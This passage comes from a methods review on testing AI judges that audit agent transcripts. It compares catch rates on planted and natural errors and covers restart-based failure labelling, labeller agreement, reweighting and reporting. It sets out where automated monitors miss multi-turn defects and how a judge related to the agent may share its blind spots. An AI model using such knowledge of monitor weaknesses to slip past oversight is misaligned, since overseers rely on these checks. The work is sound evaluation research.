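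Judges have improved a lot since 2024. After Mahmud removed the six mislabelled designs, 11 of the 12 reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, and the exception was Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. Mahmud's task differs too much from Kamoi and colleagues' for a direct comparison, but low catch rates are no longer the rule. The common fault among Mahmud's reviewers was rejecting sound designs, at rates from 2% to 59%.

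Mahmud also ran the most direct comparison of planted and natural errors. Each of 42 designs had a version with a natural bug, a version with a planted bug that changed a single operator, and a correct version used as the clean counterpart for both. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the 12 missed more natural bugs than planted ones. They rejected the correct version about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%). A developer relying on the planted bugs would expect the reviewers to miss 18 of every 1,000 bugs, but they would actually miss 56 of every 1,000 natural ones.

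Mahmud plausibly suggests that a swapped operator stands out as a single wrong token, while a natural bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. The reported p < 0.001 probably overstates the significance because the test pools 12 reviewers who all read the same 42 designs, so a few difficult natural bugs could account for most of the 28 misses.

McAleese and colleagues found the opposite at OpenAI, where planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch. Their contractors wrote the bugs by hand and were supposed to check that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, but this rule was not strictly enforced. In Mahmud's test, each planted bug changed a single operator. Planted errors can therefore be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending on who writes them and how hard they try to hide them.

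### Errors that no single step contains

Most planting methods change one step, but the ordering agent in *Catching One in Five* made many errors that a researcher couldn't create that way. The agent takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and an AI judge scores its conversations. Human reviewers read the same conversations in full and recorded a problem pattern when a fault recurred. In one batch they confirmed nine patterns, and the automated check had caught two of them (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the check flagged none.

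The table lists some of the defects and the study's rating of how well the judge catches each. The last column adds the edits needed to plant the same defect in a finished log.

| Defect | Evidence needed | Judge's catch rate | Edits needed to plant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One turn | Medium | Change one reply |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium | Change one reply |
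| Cart item that the customer never ordered | Several turns | Low | Add the item and correct every later total |
| Explicit "confirm" that doesn't place the order | Several turns | Very low | Remove the order and rewrite the later replies |
| Agent still treats the case as escalated after "never mind" | Whole session | Almost none | Rewrite every reply after that message |

The errors that the judge misses most often also take the most work to plant. Suppose the agent in the invented shop offers to cancel a kettle order, and the customer asks how long refunds take. The agent answers, then offers to update the customer's phone number, and the customer says "yes, go ahead with that order". The agent updates the phone number and closes the case without cancelling the kettle. The error is the missing cancellation, and each reply looks reasonable by itself.

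Such an error also has no obvious location. A researcher could blame the step that raised the phone number too early, the step that misread the "yes", or the step that closed the case. Exact labels are the main advantage of planting errors, and researchers who want them will tend to avoid cases like this and plant local errors instead.

Researchers can plant errors more carefully than by altering a number at random. The wrong cancellation in the lamp log is a single edited step, but the judge still has to compare it with the order list to find the error. A researcher can also corrupt the cart during a live run and let the agent continue, so that the later totals match the corrupted cart.

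The low catch rates in *Catching One in Five* are only partly due to how the judge reads conversations. The automated check ignores the judge's scores and fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a hard-coded rule. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes caused a conversation to fail the check. Scoring the judge's notes would give a far higher catch rate than counting the alerts that reach the developer, so researchers should say which of these a planted-error test measures.

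The study also covers only one agent, and a program generated the conversations, deliberately choosing many multi-turn scenarios. Simple errors would probably make up a larger share in conversations with real customers. The human labels are also incomplete. When two annotators independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

Planted transcripts usually contain a single error, while natural failed runs contain several, most of which the agent repairs. Adding a few harmless or repaired errors to both the faulty log and its clean counterpart would make the test harder and more realistic. The right answer for the clean log would then have to be "no unrepaired error", because that log would contain errors too.

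### Planted and natural faults in DataTrace

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) tested whether AI systems rank in the same order on planted faults as on natural ones. The systems are agents that investigate broken data pipelines, using tools to search for evidence instead of reading a finished transcript. But their task resembles a judge's, because they have to trace a wrong result back to its source.

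In one case, a company's daily revenue is shown as $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The agent can inspect tables, code, logs and user reports, and must name the one object responsible. Here, that object is a table that serves the previous day's exchange rates. Top-1 accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent names the right object.

A program creates the planted faults by damaging a working pipeline, re-running it and recording the symptom. The natural faults come from BIRD-CRITIC, a collection of real users' problems with database queries. Kwok and colleagues turned a user's faulty query into a report in an otherwise sound database. In one case, the user wanted cards that met three of four criteria, but the query required all four.

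The first comparison used 43 planted faults and 10 natural ones, and each model attempted every fault twice. The second used newer models, with 128 planted runs per model and 40 natural incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't complete one of the natural incidents.

| Model | Planted faults | Natural faults |
|---|---|---|
| **First comparison** | | |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
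| **Second comparison** | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0.0% |

In both comparisons, the models rank in the same order on planted and natural faults. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Two random rankings of three models agree one time in six, and the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 is so large that almost any reasonable test would put them in the same order. On the natural faults in the first comparison, GPT-5 was right in 14 of 20 runs and GPT-5 mini in 9 of 20. The 95% intervals (48–85% and 26–66%) overlap, and they would be wider if they accounted for the 20 runs covering only ten incidents.

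Judges' accuracy on planted errors does not carry over to natural ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on natural errors than on planted ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 41% on planted errors to 5% on natural ones, so no single correction factor could convert planted scores into natural ones.

The kinds of fault barely overlapped either. Kwok and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance, which compares the share $p_k$ of planted faults of kind $k$ with the share $q_k$ of natural ones:

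$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

In the first comparison, the distance between the mixes of natural and planted faults was 1.0, on a scale where 0 means the mixes are identical and 1 means they have no kind of fault in common. Nearly all the natural faults were queries that ran smoothly but answered the wrong question, while the planted ones included duplicated records, renamed columns and wrong joins between tables. The natural faults were also more often silent. Because the mixes don't overlap, a researcher can't make the planted set match the natural one by giving some of its faults more weight.

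The mix of faults matters because a model's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fault. Kwok and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts an answer only if the agent inspected at least half of the relevant evidence. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol found every duplicated-key fault but only 8% of the renamed columns. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on duplicated keys, 85% to 23%, but lower on missing uniqueness rules, 50% to 100%. In a test with only these two kinds, GLM-5.2 would score higher overall whenever duplicated keys made up less than about 45% of the faults. The percentages for missing uniqueness rules probably come from only about six runs per model, so the 45% threshold is uncertain, but the example shows how a planted set could rank two judges in the wrong order.

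In the natural set, the faulty object is always the report that contains the user's query, so an agent that always blamed the report would score 100%. This could explain some of the results, since a strong model may have scored almost perfectly by inferring from the user's complaint that the report was the problem. Reading the complaint wasn't enough to identify the report, though. All three models in the first comparison opened the complaint every time, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini inspected all the relevant evidence, yet GPT-5 failed to name the report in 30% of runs and GPT-5 mini in 55%.

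The agents' wrong answers also differed between planted and natural faults. On planted faults, they tended to blame something downstream of the real cause. In their 15 wrong submissions on natural faults, they blamed something upstream six times, something off the path nine times, and never anything downstream. This may simply be because a report comes at the end of a pipeline and has little after it to blame. Still, a researcher who had seen only the planted faults would have concluded that these agents habitually mistake consequences for causes.

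Kwok and colleagues say that planting errors broadens the range of faults tested but doesn't reproduce the natural mix, and that three models are too few to guarantee that the ranking holds in general. They add that the second comparison is less closely matched than the first because its planted faults come from a wider range of databases.

### Errors on artificial tasks

An artificial task can make a transcript unrepresentative even before anyone plants an error in it. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, had seven language models write Python classes for tasks from ClassEval, a hand-made benchmark, and from real open-source projects. The models passed 84–89% of the tests on the benchmark but 25–34% on the real projects.

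They also failed in different ways. The table gives the share of test failures by type, with the real classes split into those from before and after the models' training cutoff.

| Failure | What happened | Benchmark | Older real code | Newer real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion error | The code ran but gave a wrong result | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| Attribute error | The code used a feature that an object doesn't have | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
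| Type error | The code used the wrong kind of value | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Name error | The code used an undefined name | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The models made all of these errors themselves, so none were planted. But researchers often plant errors in runs of benchmark tasks, and errors modelled on benchmark failures would mostly be wrong results in code that runs. In real projects, the models more often misunderstood the surrounding code. A judge might find those errors easier to detect, because an agent that runs its code will have an error message in its log, or harder, because the judge would need to know the rest of the project.

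The percentages may exaggerate the contrast because Rahman and colleagues counted failures by test, so one missing attribute could fail every test of a class and be counted several times. The difference is still large enough that collecting natural failures from a benchmark doesn't guarantee a realistic mix.

### When the planted mistakes match the natural ones

One way to try to solve these problems is to copy natural errors exactly. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this for arithmetic in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They tried to teach three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles.

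The researchers first studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions only, then wrote a program to produce similar ones. In a fifth of the new training solutions, the program replaced one to four steps, each with a wrong step, an admission of the mistake and the correct step. For example, it might change the answer to 9,872 + 86,380 from 96,252 to 106,252 by adding an incorrect carry. The models trained on the admission and the correction, but not on the wrong step.

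The planted arithmetic errors matched the natural ones unusually well. Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of each step. The model's exact error appeared among them in 95% to 99% of cases.

The training still achieved little. Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two of the models and did not rise for the third. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after an error and let the trained models continue. The table shows how often the models recognised the mistake. The natural errors came from the same base model after it was trained only on correct solutions.

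| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Gemma's multiplication result is the most striking, because the planted errors covered 99% of the errors Gemma made itself. Wu and colleagues didn't measure this coverage for Sudoku. Models also didn't always fix the errors they recognised. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

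Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's own errors depend on their context in a way that planted errors don't. A program can insert a carry error into any addition, including one the model would find easy. The model's own carry errors occur where it tends to get the answer wrong, and it may tend to repeat the mistake when it checks the step. Two identical errors can therefore differ in how easily a particular model detects them.

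Judges may catch planted errors at a different rate than natural ones, even when the planted errors are of the same types or give the same wrong answers. The risk of a difference is probably greatest when the judge and the agent are the same model or closely related models, because the judge may accept a wrong step for the same reason that the agent made it.

The experiment doesn't show that tests with planted errors overestimate every judge's ability. These models, like Kong and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, had trained on planted errors and may have learned the style of those errors. They were also very small by current standards, and they were continuing a solution rather than reading another system's log.

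Training on planted errors has worked elsewhere. McAleese and colleagues trained critic models mostly on code with planted bugs. On code with natural errors, people preferred the models' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. The results could be better than in the arithmetic experiment because the critics came from the GPT-4 family, or because people had tried to make the planted bugs subtle.

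In early experiments, Wu and colleagues tried using a language model to write subtler errors, but it often announced that it was making a mistake or wrote something implausible. They thought that better examples in the prompt might help. Stronger models probably do this better now, but a researcher should still search a planted set for such admissions, because a judge could rely on them instead of finding the errors.

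## Checking a planted set against natural failures

A researcher can check a planted set against errors the same agent made on its own. To do this, the researcher collects and labels natural failures, compares their mix with the planted one, reweights the planted results to fit the natural mix, and reports the judge's scores on both sets. Labelling is the hardest part, because people and models often disagree about which step caused a run to fail.

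### Collecting natural failures

The natural failures should come from the agent whose logs the judge will read, because the mix of failures changes from agent to agent. Naagarajan and Streif ran several agents on the same airline tasks. Some action had made the task impossible to complete in 35% of one agent's failures and in none of another's. The domain matters too, since for a single agent the share of such failures was 36% on airline tasks and 2% on retail tasks.

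The researcher also needs a way to find failures that doesn't depend on the judge. If the judge picks the failed runs, it will have caught all of them by definition. Customer complaints leave out failures that nobody noticed. In the invented shop, a program could take a random sample of conversations and compare the final state of the orders with what each customer asked for. Running the judge on the successful conversations in the sample would give its false-alarm rate on real logs.

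Mohammadi compared planted and natural faults on a small scale. The planted set had equal numbers of six types of fault. When a small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, ran the simulated support desk for 60 cases, automatic checks found 13 failures, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too soon. The checks can't detect two of the six types, so the natural failures may be more varied than these 13 suggest.

Small samples also miss rare kinds of error. With 60 natural failures, the researcher has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a kind that makes up 5% of failures, but only a 45% chance for a kind that makes up 1%.

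### How well labellers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of runs on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators started from the failing test in a coding run and worked backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision had led there. Two people labelled 15% of the runs independently, and their kappa for the critical step was 0.73. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports 0.78 for the earliest decisive step. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people reviewed and finalised every one. Their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94 on the main labels, though working from the same draft may have brought their answers closer together.

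Agreement can be much lower on long runs. LongRCA Bench's annotators agreed 40% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4 because people would almost never agree by chance on runs that long.

A written rule helps when several steps could count as the error. For example, *TRAJDEBUG* prompts its models to assign a repeated flawed strategy to the step where it first appeared. The researcher should also keep the runs that annotators dispute and score them as a separate group, because dropping them would leave a natural set of unusually clear failures.

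Perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the labels are right. Two annotators who both look for the first visible mistake will agree even if the run was already beyond recovery by then.

### Restarting agents in the middle of failed runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (October 2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared such labels with measured falls in an agent's chance of success. For 47 failed runs of a coding agent, they rebuilt the working environment as it stood after various steps and let the agent continue from each point many times. The share of successful continuations estimates $V(h_t)$, the chance that the agent will still succeed given its history up to step $t$. They call the step with the largest fall in $V$ the decisive step.

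Four OpenAI models then read the 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones, and each named the first mistake or answered that there was none. Among pairs from different model generations, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often, giving the same answer on 21 of the 57 runs, including those where both found no mistake. They agreed on 14 of the 47 failed runs. Judges from all three generations gave the same answer on only 3 of the 57 runs. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, agreed on 52, so counting them as two independent votes would make a majority label look more reliable than it is.

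The two newest judges also flagged mistakes in 8 of the first agent's 10 successful runs, and in all 10 successful runs from a second, weaker agent. A successful run can contain a slip that the agent repaired, but the prompt asked only for errors that contribute to a wrong outcome. The older judges flagged only three or four of the first agent's successful runs, but they found no mistake in about a quarter of its failed ones. A human annotator with a software background flagged 1 of 10 successful runs and also found no mistake in 7 of 30 failed ones.

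Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the steps that judges had named, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success, $V$, didn't fall. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts after step 5 and in none of 32 after step 6, where it ran a harmless file search based on a wrong idea about the bug. Three judges named step 17, where the agent first states that idea in full. The fourth named step 49, a test run that passed.

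The judges may still have been right about some of the 64 steps. $V$ depends on the agent's own habits. If the agent nearly always makes a certain mistake at a certain point, its chance of success is already low before then, so making the mistake barely lowers it. The estimates are also noisy. If a step really cut the chance of success from 35% to 25%, 16 restarts on each side would still show no drop about a third of the time. The study does show that a label for the first mistake and a measurement of where the agent lost the task can point to different steps, so a researcher has to say which one the natural set uses.

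Restarting also takes too much compute and works on too few runs to label a whole natural set. Each run took 331 continuations on average, about 55 of which only tested the judges' labels. About a quarter of the runs couldn't be reproduced exactly, often because a command printed random values. The method also needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves, and only 21 of the 150 tasks qualified. The agent failed 28 of the others in all eight attempts, and on such tasks $V$ starts close to zero and can't fall.

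Many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, $V$ fell gradually, with no one step responsible for half the loss. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest fall in 28% of cases and came within three steps in 47%. For gradual failures, a label that covers a range of steps would be more accurate than a single step number.

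### Re-running from a corrected step

A researcher can also change the suspected step before restarting, which works on mistakes that the agent makes every time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office for an online shop. They restored the exact state before a chosen step $t$, replaced the agent's action $a_t$ with a proposed correction $a'$, and let the same agent continue five times. They then did the same with the original action as a placebo. With $Y_j = 1$ if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, the effect of the correction is

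$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t).$$

In the lamp log, the researcher would change 4471 to 4417 at step 5. If the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original number, the change would have raised the success rate by 80 percentage points.

The placebo, a restart with nothing changed, matters because agents often recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs this way at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had already excluded runs in which the agent often recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action, such as a refund.

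Thirteen models each proposed a step and a correction for 62 failed runs. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with an average effect of 51.3 points, though none of the differences between models was significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. There were five runs that no model repaired, so some failures probably need more than one change.

A run can also have more than one valid answer. In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer a faulty e-mail about compensation at step 43. Nine models rewrote the e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up a further order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none for the placebo. With so few continuations, the result for step 34 could be chance. If it is real, the rule that the earliest decisive error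 counts would put the label at step 34, although most models chose step 43.

Testing every step this way in a 66-step run, the average length in that study, would take 66 corrections and 660 continuations. The *TrajAudit* annotators instead picked the decisive step by reading, wrote a corrected version of it without consulting the reference solution, and resumed the agent from there. With a placebo, this takes about ten continuations per run. It can confirm that the chosen step matters, but it can't rule out that an earlier step does too.

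In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the agent redo a step, so no one has to write a correction. Restarting from an earlier, harmless step can also make the run succeed, so Shah blames the latest step where redoing it still reliably changes the outcome. In the lamp log, that is step 5, provided the agent can't undo the cancellation afterwards. Shah tested this rule only on artificial examples with known causes.

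All these methods need a copy of the environment, because nobody can take back a real refund or e-mail and try again. The copy has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. With a 5% chance of tool failure, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of 24 states, and with a 20% chance it differed in 20. The saved states were identical down to their checksums, but they left out the position of the random-number generator. Five copies restored from the same state matched one another, so comparing the copies wouldn't have revealed the problem. The final outcome didn't change in any of these cases, but researchers should still compare restored runs with the originals and report how often they match.

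### Comparing the two sets

The researcher can now compare the natural and planted errors by type, position, transcript length, dependency distance and number of errors per run.

For error types, the total variation distance used for DataTrace works well. Wang and colleagues classified the main fault in 95 failed runs. In 42% the agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, in 26% it made something up, and in 11% it misread or dropped something it had seen. The other 21% were of other kinds. A planted set divided equally among these four groups would be at a distance of

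$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.42-0.25| + |0.26-0.25| + |0.11-0.25| + |0.21-0.25|\right) = 0.18.$$

So the researcher would have to move 18% of the planted errors to other groups to match the natural mix.

Position, length and dependency distance are numbers, so the researcher can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If $F(x)$ is the share of planted errors with a value of at most $x$, and $G(x)$ is the same share for natural errors, the distance is the largest gap between them:

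$$D = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|.$$

For example, if 33% of planted errors and 60% of natural ones fall in the first third of the run, $D$ is at least 0.27. Kwok and colleagues compared the length of the path from the symptom back to the cause, a measure similar to dependency distance, and found a distance of 0.63 between planted and natural faults.

To check whether a planted set has a realistic number of errors, it is enough to compare its average per transcript with the average in natural failures. Naagarajan and Streif counted the annotated errors in 143 natural logs from the TRAIL benchmark and found that 81% had more than one. The average was about four, while most planted transcripts have one.

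A permutation test can show whether any of these differences is larger than chance would produce. The researcher pools the two sets, reassigns the "planted" and "natural" labels at random a few thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much as the real ones. Each shuffle should give all planted versions of the same base run the same label.

A test that finds no difference is weak evidence of a match when the natural set is small. With 1,000 planted errors and 30 natural ones, $D$ has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level. With 100 natural errors, 0.14 is enough. The researcher should also compare combinations of properties, such as type and position together. Two sets could each have half their errors early and half in tool calls, even if all the early errors are in tool calls in one set and none are in the other.

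When planted and natural errors occur at different positions, the researcher can sometimes correct the planted set by selecting runs whose errors fall where the natural ones do. Feng and colleagues selected runs this way partly to imitate Who&When.

### Asking readers to spot the planted errors

Two sets can match on all five properties and still read differently. A blind test, in which readers try to tell planted errors from natural ones, can detect the difference.

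Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018), in *Wronging a Right*, ran a simple version of this check on grammatical errors. They mixed 50 sentences containing machine-made errors with 50 written by language learners, and asked a reader to pick out the artificial ones with high confidence. In the set where the reader did best, 81% of the picks were right, but they covered only 26% of the artificial sentences, which works out to 13 correct picks out of 16. Kasewa and colleagues concluded that most of the errors looked human. But about a quarter were recognisable, and a judge could catch those by their style.

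The mix of errors differed too. About 13% of the learners' errors involved nouns, compared with 35–43% of the artificial ones. A reader who saw the sentences one at a time might not have noticed the difference.

Readers should label every transcript as planted or natural, even when unsure, so that caution doesn't hide their ability to tell the two apart. If 100 transcripts are half planted and half natural, a reader who guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Before the test, the researcher should match the two halves on error type and position, or readers may recognise the planted half by its subject. The researcher should also give the test to a language model, since models can pick up traces of editing that people miss. Asking readers to explain their correct answers can show what to fix, but the repaired set then needs to be tested on new readers.

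### Reweighting the planted results

If the planted errors are realistic but come in the wrong proportions, the researcher can reweight the results. Let $c_k$ be the judge's catch rate on planted errors in group $k$, and $w_k$ the share of natural errors in that group. The reweighted catch rate is

$$C = \sum_k w_k c_k.$$

In the following invented example, a judge catches 0.80 of early errors, 0.50 of middle ones and 0.70 of late ones.

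| Mix of errors | Early | Middle | Late | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted set | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Natural errors of agent A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Natural errors of agent B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.59 |

The same judge would catch 70% of agent A's errors and 59% of agent B's. A second judge that catches 65% of errors at every position would do worse than the first on agent A and better on agent B.

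The natural shares are estimates, which adds uncertainty. If the shares for agent A come from 50 natural failures and each catch rate comes from 100 planted errors, the 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.63 to 0.77.

The choice of labeller can matter more than the sample size. On the failed runs in the restart study, GPT-6.1 Sol placed at least three quarters of its labels in the first third of the run, while o3 placed at most a quarter there. Weights based on GPT-6.1 Sol's labels would look like agent A's, and weights based on o3's would be closer to agent B's. When labellers disagree this much, the researcher should calculate the reweighted rate with each set of labels and report the range.

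Reweighting also assumes that the judge catches natural and planted errors in the same group at the same rate. The researcher can test this by running the judge on the natural failures. Suppose the judge catches 25 of agent A's 50 natural failures, a rate of 0.50, but the reweighted rate is 0.70. The gap is 20 points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 35, so the planted errors are probably easier to catch than the natural ones or leave out some hard kinds.

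Reweighting can't correct for a kind of error that the researcher never planted, because the experiment has no catch rate for it. If 40% of natural errors are of unplanted kinds, the reweighted catch rate of 0.70 applies only to the other 60%. The overall catch rate could be anywhere from 0.42, if the judge misses all the errors of unplanted kinds, to 0.82, if it catches them all.

A planted set can include the same broad category of error as the natural failures but lack the specific kinds that a judge misses. Mohammadi's planted set included agents that stop too soon, a category that covers all 13 natural failures. A judge told to check each step still missed seven of the 13. In all seven, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a solution, which the planting program never produces. The judge was the same model as the agent, which may also have contributed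 to the misses.

### What to report

A published planted-error experiment should report:

- the agent, the judge and its prompt, and whether the two are related models;
- how the researchers found the natural failures, how many they collected, and how many they discarded and why;
- who labelled the failures, how often the labellers agreed before any discussion, and how many failures had no single decisive step;
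- for labels based on re-running, the number of continuations, the placebo's success rate and how often restored runs matched the originals;
- the planted and natural mixes side by side, and the result of the blind test;
- the catch rate for each group of planted errors, with the number of transcripts and base runs, and the false-alarm rate on clean logs of the same length;
- the reweighted catch rate, the catch rate on the natural failures themselves, and the share of natural failures that have no planted equivalent.
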